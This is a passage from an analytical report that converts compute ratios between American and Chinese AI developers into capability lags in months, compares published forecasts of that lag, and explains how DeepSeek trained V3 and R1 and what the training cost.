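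The fitted equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who examined the estimate, argued that this could bias it heavily in either direction. The assumption is a particular problem when calculating a lag, because a diffusion delay means that some developers have better methods than others at the same date.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. They worked with capability scores, on the scale that Epoch AI later rescaled into the ECI, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F by

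C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b reflects the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes by the same recipe, so differences in capability come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b can be calculated for other models, and among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

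The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations separately imply improvements of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. A low k makes compute look less useful, so more of the observed progress is attributed to methods. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

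When methods spread immediately, the lag can be calculated without estimating a, so the range from 1 to 50 matters much less. Under the equation above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is behind by k ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year, so the leader covers that distance in 8.4 months. The Llama generation with the lowest k (0.12) gives 6 months and the one with the highest (0.20) gives 10. Estimates of algorithmic progress that differ by a factor of five produce lags that differ by only four months, because the total pace of progress is known much better than how much of it comes from compute and how much from methods.

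If there is a delay, the division matters again. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

### Why catching up can be faster than leading

While the leader improves its methods to reach new capabilities, a follower only needs to match existing ones, and the compute required for that can fall faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute required to catch up fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

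The estimate uses a series of thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The compute needed to reach a threshold falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gives more weight to the better-documented thresholds. Individual thresholds range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines are fitted to only two or three models.

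Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, exceeded it on the benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. Part of the gain comes from the newer model's reasoning mode, which shifts some of the compute from training to answering.

Catching up is easier partly because a stronger model already exists. Followers can train on its outputs, and they try fewer failed approaches because they know the capability is achievable. The first developer to reach a level may also have got there by using a lot of compute rather than using it efficiently. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to pass one of the thresholds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large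 to come from a week's improvement in methods.

A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the result. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still considered the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models do more of their work after training. Their forecasts for one threshold were nevertheless fairly close. The author expected the required compute to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

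The catch-up rate, g, fits the version of the formula without a delay, because g already includes the time other developers took to learn the methods. It should not be used as a value of a in the general formula, because a describes the leader's own methods. After L years, the compute needed for the leader's old capability has fallen by a factor of g^L, and the follower's own compute has grown by a factor of c^L. The follower reaches that capability when the product of the two factors equals R, so L = ln R / ln(gc).

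Overall, the author thought g was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. With R = 10 and c = 5, that gives a lag of 6 months, with an interval from 4 to 12 months. These figures assume the follower is as efficient as the most efficient developer anywhere at each level. A less efficient follower would take longer.

### How sensitive the result is

The next table keeps R at 10 and varies the two rates of growth.

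| Compute growth a year (c) | Improvement in methods a year (a) | Methods spread at once | Six-month delay | Methods as old as capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 3 | 11 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 5 | 6 | 8 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 10 | 7 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 10 | 9 months | 14 months | 40 months |

If methods spread immediately, the lag is between 7 and 11 months in every row. The rows differ much more in the last column, where the lag depends only on the growth of compute, whose recent rate is uncertain. An analyst who expects a short lag from a tenfold compute ratio is therefore relying mainly on methods spreading quickly.

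Faster algorithmic progress shortens the follower's lag only if new methods reach it after a delay of less than ln R / ln c, which is 17 months for a tenfold compute ratio and fivefold annual compute growth. If the delay is longer, faster progress lengthens the lag, because the follower misses more with each month it waits. As algorithmic progress becomes very fast, the lag approaches the delay itself, so the speed at which methods spread would matter far more than the number of chips.

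### When the follower's compute grows more slowly

The calculation so far has assumed that both developers' compute grows at the same rate. In data up to 7 January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. It compared the ten largest models from China with the ten largest from elsewhere, counting only language models and models that combine language with images or other media.

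The gap between the two rates depends on the choice of models and trend line. Epoch AI got 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold when it used only the largest model in each group. A different fit to the top ten gave 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold. In every version, Chinese compute grew more slowly.

Epoch AI calculated that if Chinese developers' training compute grew 2.9-fold a year, they would need about two years to reach the level others were already using. That implies a ratio of 2.9², or 8.4, between the largest training runs. With 3.5-fold annual growth, they would need about 1.5 years, which implies a ratio of 6.5. Both ratios are close to the national ratios, though they come from different evidence.

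The two years is a forward-looking lag in compute, not a lag in capability. Developers outside China had passed the same level of compute about 16 months earlier. This backward-looking lag is shorter because their compute had been growing faster. The capability lag would be shorter still if Chinese developers had acquired some of the newer methods in the meantime.

When the two growth rates differ, R is multiplied each year by the ratio of the leader's rate to the follower's. The backward-looking formula still works at any date if it uses that date's R, because it depends on how fast the leader advanced in the past. The table starts from R = 8 and uses growth of 4.8-fold for the leader, 2.9-fold for the follower and a threefold improvement in methods.

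| | R | Methods spread at once | Methods as old as capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 9 months | 16 months |
| After one year | 13 | 12 months | 20 months |
| After two years | 22 | 14 months | 24 months |

If methods spread at once, the lag grows by 2.3 months a year. It grows by 1.4 months a year using the growth rates for the single largest models, and by 1 month a year using the alternative fit. Slower compute growth therefore takes years to produce a large lag, even though the compute ratio can nearly triple in two years.

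The forward-looking lag is already longer at the start, because its formula divides by the follower's growth rate rather than the leader's. If new methods spread immediately, an eightfold compute ratio gives a lag of 11.5 months instead of 9.4.

If Epoch AI's two rates had continued for two years from a ratio of 8.4, the ratio would have reached about 23 by January 2027, but there is little sign of such a rapid change. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, but not dramatically, and the writer guessed, without much confidence, that the gap in total compute had changed little. A constant ratio is therefore a reasonable simplification for the past few years, but it may be a poor one for the next few, because the projections for 2026 depend so much on smuggling and on which chips Beijing lets in.

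### Why a lag can shrink while the gap stays the same

Under the equation that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, a fixed compute ratio puts the follower a fixed distance behind the leader in capability. The lag in months depends on how quickly the leader covers that distance. If the leader speeds up and the follower keeps pace, the lag shortens even though the compute ratio and the capability gap stay the same.

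The ECI shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by only 6 points a year. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and 0.84 units higher on the older scale. At that ratio, a tenfold compute deficit lowers a model's score by roughly 9 ECI points. Estimates from the three Llama generations range from 7 to 11 points.

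If progress speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, the lag represented by a 9-point gap falls from 18 months to about 8, because each month of progress adds more than twice as much capability. Chinese developers would still have a tenth of the compute and score 9 points lower, so the shorter lag would not by itself show that China had gained ground or that the export controls had stopped working.

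This comparison assumes that k stayed the same after the change to reasoning models. If compute has become more or less valuable for these models, the 9-point distance has changed too.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

In the formula, R must be the ratio between the two countries' largest training runs, measured in compute. Analysts often have only national figures, and using those means assuming that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest runs. For the invented countries A and B, with c = 5, a = 3 and no delay, the flow ratio of 15 gives a lag of 12 months, while the run ratio of 2 gives a lag of 3 months. The choice of ratio can affect the result more than any plausible disagreement about algorithmic progress.

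The conversion also assumes smooth growth, but the highest ECI score rose in four steps between February and June 2026, four to seven weeks apart. A three-month lag is only about twice as long as one of these intervals, so a single release can change it substantially. The same irregularity hardly affects a 15-month lag.

The formula holds only if capability depends on effective compute alone, so that two developers with equal effective compute would score the same whatever their data, staff or access to a stronger model's outputs. The formula also leaves out any methods the follower invents. If the leader is slow to adopt them, the real lag is shorter than calculated.

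The most doubtful assumption may be that compute and methods contribute separately, because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models at two sizes. One group of methods, including a now common way of encoding word order, helped at both sizes and together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Another group made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. Both sizes were tiny by commercial standards, so the experiments show the pattern but not how strong it is in the largest runs.

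*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training compute grows. Developers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Later they rebalanced training towards more data and fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper's experiments, modern transformers needed 6.3 times less compute than LSTMs in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

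If that is right, much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from using more compute with methods that everyone already had. If all of it did, the leader a year ago had today's methods and a fifth of today's compute. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would then be a full year behind, even if every new method spread immediately. The lag in years is ln R / ln c in this case too, so a tenfold ratio means 17 months rather than 10.

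The evidence for this extreme case is thin. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Growing compute also can't explain why capabilities kept rising in a year when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI considers better training data the more likely cause. How much a follower gains from that depends on whether it can obtain or produce similar data, which is harder to observe than whether it has read a paper.

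## Published forecasts of the lag

Most analysts who forecast the lag don't show how they converted a compute deficit into months. The formula makes their forecasts easier to compare by showing what each analyst would have to believe about compute growth and the spread of methods. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations here again assume that the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold a year.

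### One Chinese project against one American company

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China will be three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group replied in a 2025 post, "Why America Wins".

The reply starts from the group's estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and all other countries 10%. The group expected little change through 2027, even if smuggling continued and Chinese factories made more chips. According to public reports, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group estimated that the controls made compute 60% more expensive for them. These figures imply that China was adding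 about a sixth as much compute as the United States, close to the existing ratio of one-fifth.

The formula converts a fivefold compute ratio into a lag of 7 to 12 months, depending on how quickly methods spread. The group forecast a shorter lag because it expected China to concentrate its compute. At the time, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China begins pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, into a single national project. American compute stays divided among companies, and the largest share held by one of them is 15 to 20% of the world's, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project has.

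The AI Futures Project does not publish a calculation that converts that ratio into a lag of 3 to 6 months. The formula gives 2 to 3 months if methods spread immediately, 4 to 6 months if the Chinese project gets them half a year late, and 3 to 5 months if its methods lag by as much as its capabilities. The forecast therefore follows from its inputs if new American methods take some time to reach China.

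The group regards these inputs as generous to China because they assume both weak enforcement of the controls and almost complete Chinese centralisation by 2027. If China doesn't centralise, the calculated lag grows considerably. Based on the 2024 compute shares, OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Google had 15 times as much. Those ratios imply lags of 7 to 12 months even if DeepSeek had every new method immediately.

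### Whether China has centralised its compute

Like the AI Futures Project, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects centralisation and argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough chips. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could then match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, and possibly keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But China would struggle by 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

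These chip counts are not adjusted for speed. Up to 1.9 million of China's chips were H20s or a planned successor. If all were H20s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of only about 285,000 H100s. China would therefore lose the ability to match a given American cluster sooner than the chip counts suggest.

There is little sign that China has centralised its AI industry. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* described it as several large companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups. War on the Rocks says competition among them is so fierce that price wars are destroying profit margins across the industry. It argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does.

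China's government launched a programme for pooling compute, the National Unified Computing Power Network, in 2022. According to CSIS, the network connects computing centres across the country and aimed to supply more than 300 exaFLOP per second by 2025. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 300,000 H100s, or 11% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Even at its target, the network would have far less than the two-thirds of China's compute that the AI Futures Project expected to go to one developer. Connecting computing centres also doesn't give all their chips to one developer.

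Recent estimates of the compute available to developers are also evidence against centralisation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) reports an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure as a ratio between the two countries, but it more likely compares labs, since the national ratio by user was only about 5 a year earlier. If so, American labs have a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese labs have of theirs, the reverse of what the AI Futures Project expected.

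The group's forecast of national shares has been more accurate. Epoch AI's October 2026 count gave the United States 72% and China about 10%, not including chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Chinese models were still only about six months behind, which is close to the forecast. But the group based its forecast of such a short lag on a concentration of compute that hasn't happened, so the forecast's accuracy is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

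### Theft and talent

In the scenario, China also steals American methods and the weights (trained parameters) of finished models. Stealing methods shortens the diffusion delay. With a compute ratio of 2, removing a six-month delay halves the calculated lag.

Stolen weights have a more temporary effect. On the day of the theft, China's lag is the time since the American company finished the stolen model. The lag then grows as the American company builds better models, until China's own training catches up with the stolen one. China would need to steal repeatedly to stay closer than its own compute would allow, and it would still need chips to run the stolen models and do research with them.

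The AI Futures Project expects methods to leak even without espionage. Tighter security could slow this, but researchers might leave if their employers isolated them on a guarded site without phones.

Some readers objected that China's larger pool of researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. The group replied with its model of automated AI research, in which AI systems increase the number of researchers a thousandfold, each as productive as the best human. Research speeds up only 25-fold because the researchers share a fixed amount of compute for their experiments. The group argues that, on this scale, an advantage of two to four times in human talent makes little difference.

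That comparison understates the possible effect of talent. If each doubling of researchers sped up research by the same proportion, the group's figures would imply that research goes 1.4 times as fast with twice as many researchers and 1.9 times as fast with four times as many. A country whose methods improved at nearly twice the normal rate would have a substantial advantage. The group's point about leaks answers the objection better, because American companies could adopt Chinese methods too.

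### A tenfold advantage as one to two years

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a simpler conversion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), in which a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. His example of a generation was the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI released those models 29 months apart, so half to one generation would be 15 to 29 months, slightly longer than one to two years.

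Alexander doesn't explain how he got his range. For a tenfold compute ratio, the formula gives a lag of 10 months if methods spread immediately and 17 months if China's methods are as old as its capabilities. The lower half of his range is therefore reasonable, but a two-year lag would require the leader's training compute to grow more slowly. Even with methods that old, it would have to grow only 3.2-fold a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

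He thinks that most advances in method quickly spread from one country to the other, by ordinary diffusion or theft, which favours a shorter lag. On that assumption, a two-year lag would require effective compute, including improvements in method, to grow only 3.2-fold a year. By Epoch AI's count, training compute alone was growing faster than that.

Alexander used the rule to argue that safety regulation would hardly affect the race. If testing and disclosure added 1 to 2% to the cost of training, a tenfold American compute advantage would fall to about 9.8-fold. Under his rule, that would shorten the American lead by three to six days. By contrast, he warned that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold, a lead of roughly four to seven months under the same rule.

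He also describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a gap of one to two years in models, rather than the four to five that might result from failing to obtain foreign chips and methods. Compute alone can't easily account for the larger gap. Even if each factor of ten in compute added two years of lag, a gap of four to five years would require a compute ratio of 100 to more than 300, and the largest national ratio in IFP's projections is 31.

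### Two to three years of compute

Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View looked for the date when American developers had as much compute as Chinese developers have now, instead of starting from a ratio. Two machine-written summaries report her comparison. According to AgentWiki's *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, Chinese labs had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023, a difference of two and a half years. It also gives the difference as eighteen months, which contradicts its own dates. PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls* gives a compute deficit of two to three years.

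Both summaries contrast this with an observed capability lag of six to eight months, and AgentWiki treats the difference as evidence that Chinese labs are unusually efficient. Part of the difference comes from how the compute deficit is converted into a capability lag. A compute deficit of 30 months implies a capability lag of 30 months only if Chinese labs' methods are also 30 months behind. If new methods reach Chinese labs immediately, the calculated lag is 18 months when the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and 15 months when it grows threefold.

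The compute ratio implied by the 30-month lag also depends on the growth rate. American labs would have 56 times as much training compute as Chinese labs if compute grew fivefold a year, and 16 times as much if it grew threefold, which matches the later IFP estimate. The slower rate is plausible here because the comparison covers all of the labs' training compute. Their largest runs can grow faster for a while if they put a rising share of that compute into a single run.

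### From sixteenfold compute to thirteen months

IFP's forecast is one of the few that start from a ratio of compute between developers. According to ChinaTalk, IFP used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert the sixteenfold advantage into a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months, which leaves a lag of 6.5 months. The distillation estimate is based partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's outputs.

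The formula gives 12 months for a ratio of 16 when methods spread immediately, so the 13-month figure looks like the lag of a follower with fewer chips but equally good methods. ChinaTalk uses that figure to help estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers at all. But in that case China couldn't copy American methods either, and if Chinese researchers didn't develop equivalents, the lag would be nearer 21 months.

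The table compares the forecasts that can be tied to a ratio with the formula's results. The first calculated figure in each row applies if methods spread immediately, and the second applies if the follower's methods are as old as its capabilities.

| Forecast | R | Published lag | Calculated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, with Chinese centralisation | 1.5 to 2 | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 5 months |
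| Alexander's rule | 10 | 12 to 24 months | 10 to 17 months |
| Exponential View, with threefold compute growth | 16 | 24 to 36 months | 15 to 30 months |
| IFP, before distillation | 16 | 13 months | 12 to 21 months |

### Tighter and looser controls

*Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) introduced an Epoch AI newsletter whose first issue examined how export controls on high-performance chips affect Chinese companies' ability to develop AI models and deploy them to customers. Only the effect on development enters the formula directly, but limits on deployment can also slow development, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers during training.

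In May 2025, ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a commentary also published as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), forecast that Chinese models would catch up despite China's smaller total compute. It blamed failures in the export controls, including the sale of the A800 and H800, TSMC's illicit production for Huawei, and a leak about the coming memory restrictions that gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. By the end of 2026, the best Chinese models still hadn't caught up.

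Anthropic argues in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States could secure a much longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, by acting against both export-control evasion and distillation. By the formula, that lead requires a compute ratio of 15 to 225 if methods still spread immediately, or 5 to 25 if China's methods lag as much as its capabilities do. Reaching the top of Anthropic's range therefore depends on slowing the spread of methods as well as restricting chips and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of copying its models.

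A more modest estimate followed tighter rules on rented chips. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the lag could reach nine months, up from three to six months, if distillation also became harder. It reported that Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute gives a rough check on that estimate. Removing all rented chips would multiply the national ratio by about 1.6 and add two to three months to the lag. A lag of three to six months would become one of five to nine months. Losing rented chips could therefore account for a nine-month lag only at the top of that range. Below that, distillation would have to explain the rest. The effect on released models would take time to appear, because companies have already trained some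 models they have yet to release.

Looser controls would shorten the lag. In its analysis of the proposed B30A chip, IFP argued that sales would give Chinese labs supercomputers as powerful as those of American labs at a similar cost. It projected that large sales would reduce the national flow ratio for 2026 from 31 to 4 or less. If the ratio between the largest training runs eventually fell by as much, the calculated lag with immediate diffusion would drop from 15 months to about 6. This would take time, because China would still have a smaller stock of older chips.

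The value of such sales also depends on the chips' age. IFP found that developers had used earlier generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. It therefore expected the H200's generation to remain useful for such training throughout 2026. An H200 that reaches a Chinese company in 2028 may shorten the lag less than one that arrives in 2026.

ChinaTalk argues that limiting American developers' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Halving the American labs' compute would, by the formula, reduce their advantage from 16-fold to 8-fold and the lag from 12 months to 9. If American companies instead held finished models back for six months, ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from those models.

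### Whether China will catch up at all

If both countries' compute grows at the same rate and methods keep spreading as before, the formula gives a constant lag. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also expects a steady gap, but because he thinks Chinese labs will keep reproducing the leading capabilities within months. *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, published in Faster, Please!, quotes this view. He thinks the contest over capacity to supply AI to customers worldwide is more important.

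Other forecasts are more doubtful about Chinese prospects. Recorded Future (2025), an intelligence company, judged that China was unlikely to achieve a lasting lead on its desired timeline, though Chinese models might sometimes outperform American ones. Researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Their estimate deserves some weight because they know their own companies' resources, but they may have reasons to emphasise a shortage of chips.

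In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were too short of compute to truly reach the frontier. Within days, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models. Kimi K3's failure to reach the frontier is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast, but that forecast gives little indication of how many months behind China will be.

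### What a lead is worth

A lag matters more when the leader makes more progress during it. With the 25-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's model, three months would bring more than six years of progress at the ordinary pace, and six months more than twelve, so a gap that matters little between two chatbots could be decisive.

Such a speed-up would also change the length of the lag. Suppose the leader's methods improve 25 times as fast as before, while training compute still grows fivefold a year. A follower with half the leader's compute and immediate access to its methods would then be only nine days behind, according to the formula. If the follower had to wait three months for those methods, it would be about three months behind. Chips would still matter, because each country would need them to run its AI researchers and their experiments.

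The 25-fold figure comes from the group's model, not from measurement, and applies only once AI systems are far more capable than today's. If AI speeds up research only fivefold, the leader would make 15 months of ordinary progress in three months. With no speed-up, the leader would only have a better model for three months.

If AI improves without such a sudden acceleration (a slow takeoff), a model that is a year behind but already used throughout the economy may be more useful than a better one that few organisations have adopted. Astral Codex Ten describes China as hoping to offset weaker models by using them more widely in factories, robots and weapons. That strategy makes much less sense if the leader is about to automate AI research.

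A lead could also give American companies time to slow down and make their systems safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow AI development before Chinese projects pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A six-month lead could allow a three-month delay to test a model, but not a two-year pause.

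The date of any takeoff also matters, because the compute ratio may change. The AI Futures Project expects the critical period in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmaking would still be well behind. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays mediocre. Strong enforcement, including controls on manufacturing equipment and components, could delay independence until the late 2030s. The group agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, partly because it can expand its electricity supply more easily.

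Making its own chips would not necessarily give China as much compute as the United States. The group warned that weak enforcement could reduce the American lead to almost nothing by 2030. That date looks too early given Epoch AI's later production estimates, in which Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in 2030. Such a deficit could still put China several months behind in the early 2030s, which would matter most if AI research were accelerating by then.

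## What DeepSeek V3 and R1 cost to train

DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours it used to train V3 and R1, so outsiders can check their compute more closely than that of most leading American models. V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, worth $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1, a reasoning model built from V3 and released in January 2025, took another 147,000 hours, worth $294,000. These sums cover only the final training. DeepSeek spent far more on chips, experiments and staff, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

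### V3's final training run

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. The initial training on text took just under two months and accounted for nearly all of the cost.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
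| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training on example answers, and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only active parameters because the others do no arithmetic for that token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. The rule of thumb gives 222 billion per token, probably because it leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones.

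The chip-hours are plausible too. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours requires an average of about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's rated speed on 16-bit numbers (the H100 has the same rating), a little below the 40% that earlier sections assumed for other clusters. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the token count and chip-hours are DeepSeek's own claims.

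### How DeepSeek saved compute, memory and time

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the parameters belong to many small networks called experts. In most layers, a routing step picks eight experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The remaining experts are not used for that token, so the model can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token in training, about ten times as much as V3.

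Such a model wastes compute if the routing step favours a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, which adjusted the routing after each training step so that overloaded experts were slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused experts slightly more likely.

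DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs to generate text. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token in a conversation to relate new tokens to them, and chips often spend more time reading this record than doing arithmetic. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs the details when it needs them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the compressed record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The saving matters most when the model is answering users, but it also helps during reinforcement learning.

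DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take up twice the memory and in theory take the chip twice as long to multiply. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so there is a risk of rounding error. If a large set of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually large number leaves the rest with very little precision. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept higher precision for sensitive parts of the model. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error was within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

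Nvidia had cut the speed at which H800s in the same server exchange data from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and a mixture-of-experts model has to move tokens between chips constantly. In training V3, the chips would have spent about as long moving data as computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves data for one batch of text while the chips compute on another. Without this overlap, the run could have taken up to twice as long. The company also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers were less than a third as fast as those within them.

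Of these techniques, only mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic and DualPipe let each chip perform more FLOP per hour, so they reduce the cost of training but not the training compute that Epoch AI counts. Comparing models by FLOP therefore leaves out part of what DeepSeek achieved.

According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques but had not published them, while other techniques were new. American university researchers reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers soon after R1's release, which makes outright fabrication unlikely.

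### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, could train V3 to write out its working before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Nature*, describes the procedure.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each one, by comparing the final result with the known solution or running the code on test cases. It also rewards the model for using the required format.
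3. The program scores each answer relative to the group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only with a model that can already solve some of the problems, which is why R1 depended on V3.

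It also takes fairly little compute. The usual method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary.

DeepSeek first applied the procedure to V3's base model, the version before any training on example answers, to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of long reasoning. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

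To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, almost the same as the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for o1.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
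| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
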